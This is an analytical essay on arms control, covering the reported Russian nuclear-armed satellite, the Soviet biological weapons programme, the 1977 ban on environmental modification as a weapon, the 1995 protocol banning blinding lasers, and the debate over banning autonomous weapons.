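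Russia denies all this. Its embassy in Germany called the allegations unfounded and part of a propaganda campaign, and said Russia's space activities complied with its international obligations. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he had not seen the report but that it contained too many "alleged" and "possible" claims to take seriously, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ce spune Rusia despre informațiile privind lansarea unui satelit înarmat nuclear*.

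Outsiders cannot check the public case because it depends on what intelligence services have told governments and journalists. Even if the reports are accurate, Russia has not broken Article IV by storing the satellite near Moscow, but it would if it launched the satellite into orbit with its weapon.

Checking the satellite after launch would also be difficult. The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to installations on the moon but not for inspections in orbit. Russia has told the UN that it will no longer provide information on its military satellites, according to Space.com's *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (2026). Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites, told the site that observers can still follow these satellites and infer that they are military.

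Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed a way to check whether a satellite carries a warhead. Between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres up, protons in the Earth's natural radiation belts hit satellites. When they strike the heavy metals in a warhead, the metals release neutrons that a small satellite nearby could detect. The researchers calculate that one such satellite 4 kilometres away could confirm a warhead with more than 99 per cent probability in about a week, and that ten would need 15 hours. Cosmos-2553 orbits within this range, at about 2,000 kilometres, but a weapon in a much lower orbit would be hit by far fewer protons.

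### The secret Soviet biological programme

Biological weapons already existed when states banned them in 1972. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had run large programmes after the Second World War. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons.

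Nearly every state has now joined the Biological Weapons Convention, though Israel has not. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that held the treaty documents. But Scharre and Lamberth write that it was building its second-generation biological weapons programme when it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons that would spread anthrax, plague and smallpox.

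In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

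Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is generous, because the Soviet programme was probably the largest of its kind in history and belonged to one of the two governments whose compliance mattered most. In the convention's defence, the Soviet Union had to hide its weapons, and few other governments are known to have built any. But the treaty did not reveal the cheating or stop it. A defector revealed it, and it ended only when the Soviet state collapsed.

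### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Southeast Asia, in order to prolong the monsoon and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The operation remained secret until the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote about it in 1971.

The US government renounced weather modification as a weapon in 1972, and the Senate called for a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth trace the resulting Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 to American concern about what future technology might allow. That concern was real, but the United States had already used a crude form of weather modification in war. The ban was preemptive only for more powerful techniques that nobody had mastered, such as steering storms or setting off earthquakes.

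The convention allows research and bans only hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Its negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Nearly 80 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

Iraqi troops came closest to testing the ban in 1991, when they set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it, and lawyers disagreed about whether burning oil wells counted as manipulating a natural process. Scharre and Lamberth consider the convention a success and believe environmental weapons would undoubtedly have military value. The cloud-seeding missions only weakly support that belief, since it is still unclear how much rain they added.

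### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control works best when states want it (desirability) and can carry it out (feasibility).

Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. A weapon has high military value if it is effective, gives an army a unique capability or can decide a battle. It may seem horrible if it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately, makes a crisis more dangerous or threatens the existing political order. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on desirability. They also stress reciprocity, since governments at war hold back mainly for fear that the enemy will respond in kind.

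Feasibility has four parts:

- States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, such as "no gas".
- They must be able to comply in practice. Submarines, for example, could not warn merchant ships before attacking without exposing themselves.
- They need some way to see whether others are complying, though this need not involve formal inspections.
- The fewer states that have to cooperate, the better the chances.

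Earlier bans on similar weapons also help. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that whether an agreement is legally binding matters little, if at all.

The paper also warns that negotiators can rarely predict the details of a weapon that does not exist yet, so a preemptive ban is more likely to last if it describes the weapon's purpose. The St Petersburg Declaration banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and armies now regularly use several kinds below that weight. But they have largely avoided bullets meant to explode inside a person, which was the point of the ban.

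Gas is a useful test of this account because states had banned it before both world wars but used it widely on the battlefield only in the first. It was as horrible in 1939 as in 1915, and the major powers had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. But by then they knew that gas rarely decided battles and that an enemy could retaliate. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had also set a clearer rule by prohibiting all poison gas in war. Japan used small amounts against China, which fits the emphasis on retaliation because China had no chemical weapons of its own.

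The account fits this case well, but it does not show which factor mattered most, because the stockpiles, the law and knowledge of the weapon all changed between the wars. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was the knowledge that gas would not change the outcome, and they describe the 1925 treaty as helpful but not decisive. They also used this case to develop their account, so it was likely to fit.

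The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a more independent test, since much of the evidence appeared after 2022. Scharre and Lamberth listed it as a success. The ban drew a clear line, and few states could break it. Those conditions have changed little, but the weapon's value to Russia has probably risen. Focus's *Росія вивела зі сховища супутник із ядерною зброєю* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg column, explains that Russia lags far behind in low-orbit satellites and so has less to lose there than its rivals. Clayton Swope, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, argues that neither the United States nor China could respond symmetrically in orbit.

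On Scharre and Lamberth's account, the weapon's rising military value and the weak threat of retaliation should strain the ban, as the intelligence reports describe. But the account doesn't weight its factors, so it can explain either outcome. Military value would explain a Russian launch, while the clear line or the fear of other reprisals would explain restraint. The account is a good checklist for negotiators, but they can't use it to predict whether a particular ban will survive.

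### Restraint or lack of interest?

The record may make bans look more effective than they are, because states are more willing to ban weapons they do not want. Such bans last because nobody has a reason to break them.

Suppose states consider banning ten useful weapons and ten nearly useless ones. They ban two of the useful weapons and eight of the nearly useless ones. Armies later break both bans on useful weapons and never build the nearly useless ones. Eight of the ten bans have held, which looks impressive, but armies would have behaved the same way without any treaties.

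At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, Russia proposed a ban on submarines, and the delegates voted it down. Submarines became central to naval warfare, but they do not appear in lists of failed preemptive bans because states never agreed to one.

Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful agreements cover weapons that were not particularly effective, but argue that this cannot fully explain why those agreements succeeded. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder for them to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth say far more states would use chemical weapons if military value were all that mattered.

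The best evidence of restraint would be a funded programme that a government cancelled because of a ban. For the seabed treaty, that might be a navy's plan to put missiles on the ocean floor, dropped on legal advice. Without such a case, the treaty's clean record is weak evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. The history of laser weapons is more likely to provide such evidence, because armies had working prototypes before the 1995 ban.

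Planning documents can also show whether a government held back from using a weapon or had no interest in it. In the Second World War, Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Both governments had gas, so lack of interest does not explain why they did not use it. Historians still have to establish whether law, disgust or fear of retaliation held them back, because a treaty deserves much less credit if the reason was fear of retaliation.

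According to Scharre and Lamberth, no party to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions had used them as of 2022, while Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia, which had not joined, had used them. This is some evidence that the ban works, but it is not conclusive, because governments that expected to need cluster munitions were less likely to join.

States that accept a ban may leave it when the weapon becomes more valuable to them. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all given up anti-personnel mines, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans them. Their earlier compliance depended at least partly on feeling safe.

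Banning a weapon can be worthwhile even if the weapon turns out to have little effect, because governments often do not know in advance whether it will be useful. Germany rushed to develop gas because it might have been decisive, and only years of fighting showed that it was not. A ban that states could verify might have prevented that race.

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may soon provide better evidence of whether advance bans hold. For decades, it prohibited a weapon that states had little use for, but if the intelligence reports are right, at least one party to the ban now wants it.

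## Is the ban on blinding lasers a good precedent for autonomous weapons?

While negotiating the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a government cancelled a funded weapon, which did not happen with the seabed and orbital bans. States also adopted the laser ban in the CCW, where they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. Campaigners therefore treat it as a model. Their critics reply that armies could do without blinding lasers but will not give up autonomous weapons.

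### How the protocol came about

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a draft resolution against using lasers on people at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a history by an ICRC lawyer who followed the later negotiations, a few governments that wanted such weapons opposed the resolution, and most others thought blinding lasers were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

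The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to build such weapons. Two meetings in 1990 covered medicine, partly because governments that opposed regulation argued that it was better to be blind than dead, and that blindness was no worse than other war wounds. Laser specialists studied what a beam does to the eye, while surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other injuries. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law with some of the scientists. The participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but the vast majority favoured a new protocol to the CCW.

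Governments called the CCW's first review conference to tighten the rules on landmines, and most did not want a new weapon to distract them. Sweden insisted that the mandate allow the conference to consider one. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol, and only the United States opposed it.

Two products then made the danger harder to dismiss. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet.

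Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (May 1995) described ten American programmes, including the LCMS. The Pentagon said the weapons were meant to disrupt sights and sensors. But a gunner's sight concentrates a laser beam and sends it into the gunner's eye, so disabling the sight often meant injuring the person behind it. The Army sent two prototypes of another system, Stingray, to the Gulf War but did not use them. The Marines took a third system to Somalia in early 1995, but senior officials reportedly stopped its use at the last minute for "humane reasons".

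Members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to support a ban, and it began a review. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and supported negotiations on a ban. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch welcomed the new policy but suspected that officials had worded it to protect every existing programme.

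That suspicion proved too pessimistic about the LCMS. On 5 October, ten days into the review conference in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme. It said the United States hoped to prevent a dangerous new weapon from spreading and should lead by giving it up. China had not revealed its position before the conference, but it agreed to negotiate. The parties adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, or Protocol IV, on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998.

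The cancelled contract is good evidence of restraint, though the cancellation came before the treaty existed and should be credited to the negotiations and the campaign around them. It is weaker evidence that states will give up something they value, since by one estimate the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this kind without fully fielding a single system.

### What the protocol bans

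Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The ban covers the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The United States said the word also covered weapons with several functions, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write that meaning into the text.

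Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions", including training their troops, to avoid causing permanent blindness when they use any laser system. An earlier draft banned the use of lasers to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder would face war crimes charges, so negotiators placed the duty on governments instead.

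Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. If a soldier fires a laser at a camera that feeds a screen inside a tank, and the beam blinds someone standing beside the camera, that injury is incidental. If the soldier aims at binoculars, the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and burns the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could properly call this incidental, but Article 3 does not distinguish between the two cases. The European Parliament complained of loopholes for weapons that target optical systems.

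Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. The threshold is visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, measured with both eyes. At 20/200, a person must come within 20 feet to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet. John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, objected that acuity measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule. Read literally, the test excludes a soldier who loses the sight of one eye but still sees well with the other.

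Parties to the ban may still develop, produce and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures, which there was no time to negotiate. Negotiators also dropped a proposed article on consulting about compliance, mainly for lack of time.

It was also unclear at first whether the protocol applied to civil wars. Delegates had agreed to a clause covering them but left it out when the landmine talks broke down. Sweden declared that it would apply the protocol in every type of armed conflict, and several other governments promised to observe it in peacetime where possible, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* records.

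Many military lasers remain lawful. A range-finder measures the distance to a target, and a designator marks the target for a guided weapon. Either can damage an eye by accident. Dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, are also lawful, and American troops in Iraq used them in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. But a beam strong enough to dazzle at long range may blind permanently at close range. When the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that weapons labeled "dazzlers" could easily be used to blind people on purpose.

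The protocol also permits lasers that burn people to death. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls this an apparent anomaly and questions whether states should ban particular technologies at all. The protocol makes more sense as a bargain among governments that wanted to keep most of their lasers.

### Has the ban held?

The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 111 parties to the protocol in March 2025, compared with 128 for the CCW itself. China joined the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009, according to the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*.

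The early signs were encouraging. Doswald-Beck reported in 1996 that Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its laser from the market, and by 1998 the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes. Human Rights Watch still listed at least nine American systems that worried it. Some of the surviving programmes may have changed mainly in name. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* says that their makers now define them only as countermeasures against electronic equipment, which the protocol does not restrict. An army that obeys the protocol may therefore own a laser that can blind people.

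In November 2015 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote that no party had ever violated the ban and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. That month Human Rights Watch also claimed that nobody had ever produced such weapons. But its own 1995 research quoted an American military intelligence centre that considered it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. Britain had also put a laser called the Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s. The ban clearly came before blinding lasers were widely deployed, but it may not have come before they were first used.

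Later allegations have mostly concerned temporary effects. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard said a Chinese ship had used a military-grade laser that temporarily blinded some of the Philippine crew. China said its crew had used harmless equipment. Neither incident took place in an armed conflict, and no permanent blindness was reported, so neither would clearly violate Article 1 even if the accusations are true.

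### The case for using it as a model

On 9 November 2015, four days before CCW parties decided whether to continue discussing autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2015) released *Precedent for Preemption*, a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report argues that governments faced the same concerns about blinding lasers and still agreed on a ban.

Part of the argument rests on the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience. Speakers in 1995 called blinding lasers inhumane and abhorrent, and states banned them without first settling whether existing law already prohibited them. Sweden believed it did, but argued that a general principle was not enough when governments needed a definite answer about a new weapon. Human Rights Watch thinks the same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons, whose legality is also disputed.

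The report's argument about proliferation is more closely tied to military interests. In 1995 the ICRC said a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting had estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would face the same weapon. On this view, even an army that is ahead should prefer that nobody have the weapon. A memo from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) lists the wish to avoid an arms race among the reasons states supported the protocol. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to spread cheaply too, because they need no rare materials.

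Governments also worried in 1995 that a ban would hamper useful technology. The United States accepted the protocol on condition that it did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical devices. Armies still use lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons now routinely use them to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch says a ban on autonomous weapons would similarly allow self-driving cars and remotely controlled armed drones. It says the ban would restrict research only if the results could serve no other purpose or the researchers explicitly intended them for a fully autonomous weapon.

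All this shows that a ban can survive objections. The report relies largely on what delegates said in public, so it can't establish which arguments changed governments' minds. The sequence of events in Washington suggests that pressure from Congress and embarrassing publicity mattered at least as much as the Martens clause.

### Crootof's objection

Two weeks later, Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the two weapons have little in common. She drew on her own study of past bans and one by Sean Watts, another legal scholar, to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. These overlap with the factors that Scharre and Lamberth later listed, such as military value and visible compliance, but also include whether armies have already adopted the weapon.

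Blinding lasers met many of the twelve conditions. States understood the weapon's effects and knew what they were giving up. Crootof thought that autonomous weapons clearly met only one condition, an energetic public campaign, and that the others were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

The list is useful but makes the contrast look more fixed than it is. Some of its conditions describe the state of a negotiation, and negotiations can change them. In 1986 a ban on blinding lasers also lacked committed governments, an agreed definition and much public attention. Someone applying the list then would have given the ban much worse odds than in October 1995.

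Support for rules on autonomous weapons has changed in the same way. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) noted that only a few states had called for a ban at the CCW's 2014 meeting. By 2026 most governments were voting for the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons, though that did not necessarily mean they supported a ban. But Crootof also wrote that a ban fails in practice if the states that make or use the weapon stay out, and this is still a problem.

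### Where the two weapons differ

Supporters and critics of the precedent agree on many of the differences but disagree about their importance.

| | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One type of weapon, with a specific purpose | A broad class, including equipment in service |
| Military value | Limited | High where humans react too slowly |
| Substitutes | Guns and, possibly, dazzlers | Remote control, if there is a connection and enough time |
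| Injury | Permanent blindness | The same wounds as other weapons |
| Other uses of the technology | Range-finding, guidance, surgery | Navigation, self-driving cars, industrial robots |

Crootof argues that if a treaty defines autonomy so narrowly that no existing weapon qualifies, governments can sign without changing much, but if the definition includes weapons they already rely on, they will refuse. Human Rights Watch tries to avoid this problem by proposing a ban on only "fully" autonomous weapons. It said in 2015 that these did not yet exist, but governments had not agreed on where full autonomy begins. Banning a narrow purpose within a large family of devices, as the laser protocol does, seems more promising. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people is closer to that method than a ban on all autonomous weapons would be.

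**Military value.** Human Rights Watch itself concluded in 1995 that tactical lasers had very limited military use because they added little to the other weapons on a major battlefield. It argues that autonomous weapons' power to transform war makes a ban on them more urgent. That is a reason to want a ban, but Crootof points out that it does not make armies more willing to accept one. The argument about proliferation is a better reply because it appeals to an army's own interest, but leading states would still have to believe that their advantage will be brief and that their rivals will comply. Crootof's longer article, like Scharre and Lamberth, cites chemical weapons to show that military value is not always decisive.

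**Substitutes.** Crootof argues that states could give up permanent blinding because a dazzler can often do the same job. This is less convincing as an explanation of the 1995 ban, because several experts then doubted that anyone could build a laser that dazzled without risking permanent blindness, and American forces did not use dazzlers in Iraq until eleven years later. But soldiers did have rifles and artillery, which could stop an enemy more reliably than a laser. The obvious substitute for an autonomous weapon is one that a human operates over a radio link. That works for many drone strikes, but not when the enemy jams the signal or when a ship has only seconds to stop a missile.

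The cover of the ICRC's 1994 brochure on blinding weapons showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no equivalent picture because, as Crootof notes, a bullet from a robot does the same damage as a bullet from a sentry. Human Rights Watch answers that the offence lies in letting a machine decide to kill. Doswald-Beck also recalls that many officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians but struggled to accept any limit on how badly an army may injure enemy soldiers. A campaign against autonomous weapons that stresses the danger to civilians may therefore start with an advantage that the laser campaign lacked.

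**Dual use and detection.** According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a few lines of code may separate a lethal robot from a harmless one, and a government could remove the code before an inspection and restore it afterwards. Lasers posed a milder version of this problem. Human Rights Watch admitted that some range-finders differed little from laser weapons in their technical specifications, and distinguished them by function, mission and intent. States accepted the protocol without inspections.

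But using a blinding laser leaves evidence. A doctor can examine the victim's retina, and a cluster of similar injuries would be hard to explain away. The use of an autonomous weapon is harder to detect, because a destroyed truck looks the same whether an operator or a program selected it. Crootof cites conflicting reports about a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, to show that outsiders cannot easily tell how autonomous a weapon is. This difficulty is probably the most serious weakness of the precedent, because a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying has less reason to comply itself.

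### What carries over to the CCW

The protocol shows that the CCW can ban a weapon before armies use it widely, even though it decides by consensus. It also shows that opposition can end quickly. In January 1995 the United States was the only country opposing a laser protocol, and by September it supported one.

In return, the governments with the strongest objections got much of the wording they wanted. A small group settled Articles 2 and 3 in private consultations and presented the result as the only possible version. Many delegations complained that it was weaker than they wanted but accepted it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could expect a similar choice between a narrow protocol that includes the major military powers and a stronger treaty without them.

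States banned blinding lasers nine years after the first Swedish and Swiss proposal, but the CCW took up autonomous weapons thirteen years ago and still has no protocol on them. In 2015, Human Rights Watch hoped that states would begin formal negotiations in 2016 and finish a protocol within one or two more years.

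## Should autonomous weapons be banned before they spread?

Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons of the future. In his UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2013) recommended the milder step of national moratoriums on some aspects of these weapons while governments worked out a common policy. In 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a UN meeting in Geneva that international law must ban machines that take lives without human control and judgement, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

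Supporters of a ban make several arguments, which would justify bans of very different breadth. The argument that machines break the law of war would justify banning only the machines that break it, but if no machine should decide who dies, governments would have to ban even a perfectly accurate one.

### Can anyone use these weapons lawfully?

The law of war places its duties on people, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge whether its attacks are lawful without knowing exactly what it will strike. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though lawyers disagree about this. If the ICRC is right, the commander must be satisfied before the launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

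Autonomous weapons can distinguish some military targets from civilian ones. A weapon that looks for the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks because enemy soldiers are using them may well hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

The share of civilian targets an autonomous weapon hits depends on where it is used as well as on its sensor. Suppose a weapon recognises 99 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, it would destroy about ten of each, so half the trucks it destroyed would be civilian. On a desert track without civilian traffic, the same weapon would destroy no civilian trucks.

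People are harder to classify than vehicles. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from an army base for personal gain keeps civilian protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds leave him defenceless, becomes protected within seconds. Countries also have no agreed signal for surrender. Belgium and France understand a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States understand it as an offer to negotiate. On a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

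The rule of proportionality requires another judgement, because it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage can change after a weapon is launched. An attack on a radar beside a school may be lawful at three in the morning but unlawful at ten, when 200 children are in class. Destroying the radar may also bring much less military advantage by then if the missiles it guided have moved away.

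Opponents of new rules can reply that these concerns are a reason to obey existing law, which already forbids commanders to launch a weapon if they cannot foresee what it will do. According to the United Nations transcript of September 2026, Russia's delegate said that the law of war applied fully to these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Critics of a ban can also point out that a gunner who shells a distant crossroads cannot see whether a wounded soldier is lying there.

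The gunner, however, chooses the crossroads and the moment, and the shell lands soon afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for hours. The Russian position also leaves each government to decide what the law requires, so one army might approve a truck-hunting weapon for use in a city while another considered it indiscriminate. This is a good argument for common rules, but not for banning all autonomous weapons, because some, such as the one that hunts submarines, can probably meet the legal test.

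### Might machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that people should compare autonomous weapons with soldiers as they really behave. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge or exhaustion. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot has no emotions to affect its judgement. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even if the enemy destroys it first.

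Arkin expects robots to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and to record what nearby soldiers do, which might deter crimes. In his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any strike that broke rules programmed in advance. Heyns summarises this school of thought as arguing that rejecting the technology altogether could amount to a failure to protect life.

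A 2018 US government paper for the CCW's experts made a more modest version of the argument, based partly on existing technology. Munitions that disarm or destroy themselves leave fewer explosives behind for civilians to find. Software can help commanders learn where civilians are and estimate the effects of a strike. A weapon that identifies its target more accurately is less likely to hit something else. Russia's delegate also claimed in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had large humanitarian advantages, but gave no examples.

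Nobody has built the machine that Arkin describes. Its ethical governor would need to recognise surrender and weigh military advantage against civilian harm, judgements that the ICRC thinks nobody can reduce to code. An enemy would also try to deceive the machine, perhaps by feeding its sensors false signals, so good results on a test range might not carry over to battle. Arkin partly accepts such doubts. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, though he opposed a permanent ban.

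More accurate weapons do not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, because armies may use them more often. If a new weapon halved the civilian deaths per strike but an army made four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians would die. Common Dreams quotes an Israeli intelligence source who said that the emphasis in Gaza was "on quantity and not quality" once AI systems began selecting targets much faster than people could. Although those systems were not autonomous weapons, because Israeli officers still ordered the strikes, armies with autonomous weapons would also be tempted to strike more often.

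The answer also depends on what autonomous weapons are compared with. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the arms company Anduril, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the choice was "between smart weapons and dumb weapons". He left out guided weapons whose operators pick each target. The ICRC argues that the law of war may require a commander to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce harm to civilians. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest where no operator could keep up or stay in contact. Even there, it is a forecast about future machines, as are many of the warnings from supporters of a ban.

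### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave a criminal order. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whom the authorities should try for this crime, and rejects each candidate.

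- **The programmer** may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the machine also learns from experience, it will make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** would normally answer for a weapon that goes astray, as with a shell that misses. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be punished for something outside his control.
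- **The machine** cannot be guilty unless people can punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that suffered as people do would have a moral claim on its own side, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. The army would lose its main reason for sending a machine.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear full blame. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because the enemy's life deserves at least that much respect. If nobody can be responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, he considers using it unethical. A human operator who approved every strike would solve the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to remove the operator as combat speeds up and enemies attack radio links.

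Human Rights Watch concludes that if the authorities can't hold anyone to account for harm caused by an autonomous weapon, the law becomes less able to deter future violations.

The gap is much narrower for weapons that armies have now. Sparrow himself says that existing autonomous weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. His argument applies only to machines that act for reasons of their own. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects even the argument about future machines and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), an Oxford Uehiro Centre post based on the article, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The ICRC likewise insists that a person always makes the decision to launch.

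Supporters of a ban can answer that courts may still struggle to convict anyone, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. If the engineers tested a weapon honestly, the lawyers approved it and the commander followed the manual, each of them may have acted reasonably even though the weapon killed a family. Armies could instead appoint a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The officer would then have a strong reason to reject an unreliable weapon, but a court would be punishing him for an outcome he had not controlled.

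The argument about responsibility is a better reason to set clear rules on who is accountable for today's weapons than to ban them. It would be a much stronger reason for a ban if armies began to use weapons that kept learning in the field.

### Does a machine's decision to kill violate human dignity?

Heyns thought machines should not make certain decisions, however well they performed. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his reason, that machines "lack morality and mortality". According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he told the Human Rights Council that taking any human life deserved at least some deliberation. A soldier may deliberate badly, but he can understand what death is and decide not to fire.

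The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument in 2012 by comparing killing in war with a criminal trial. A court must hear the particular case and cannot hand the verdict to an automatic procedure, even an accurate one. Asaro argues that people similarly have a duty not to delegate the decision to use lethal force, because only a person can consider whether a particular killing is justified. Guterres has called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed" (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*).

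An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people without thinking about them individually. An artillery crew rarely knows who is under its shells. It is not clear that killing a soldier with a shell respects his dignity more than killing him with a drone that recognised his uniform. Accepting the argument could also lead to more deaths. If autonomous weapons would kill 60 civilians in a battle and human-operated ones would kill 100, refusing to use the autonomous weapons would mean accepting 40 more deaths to avoid killing the other 60 in an undignified way.

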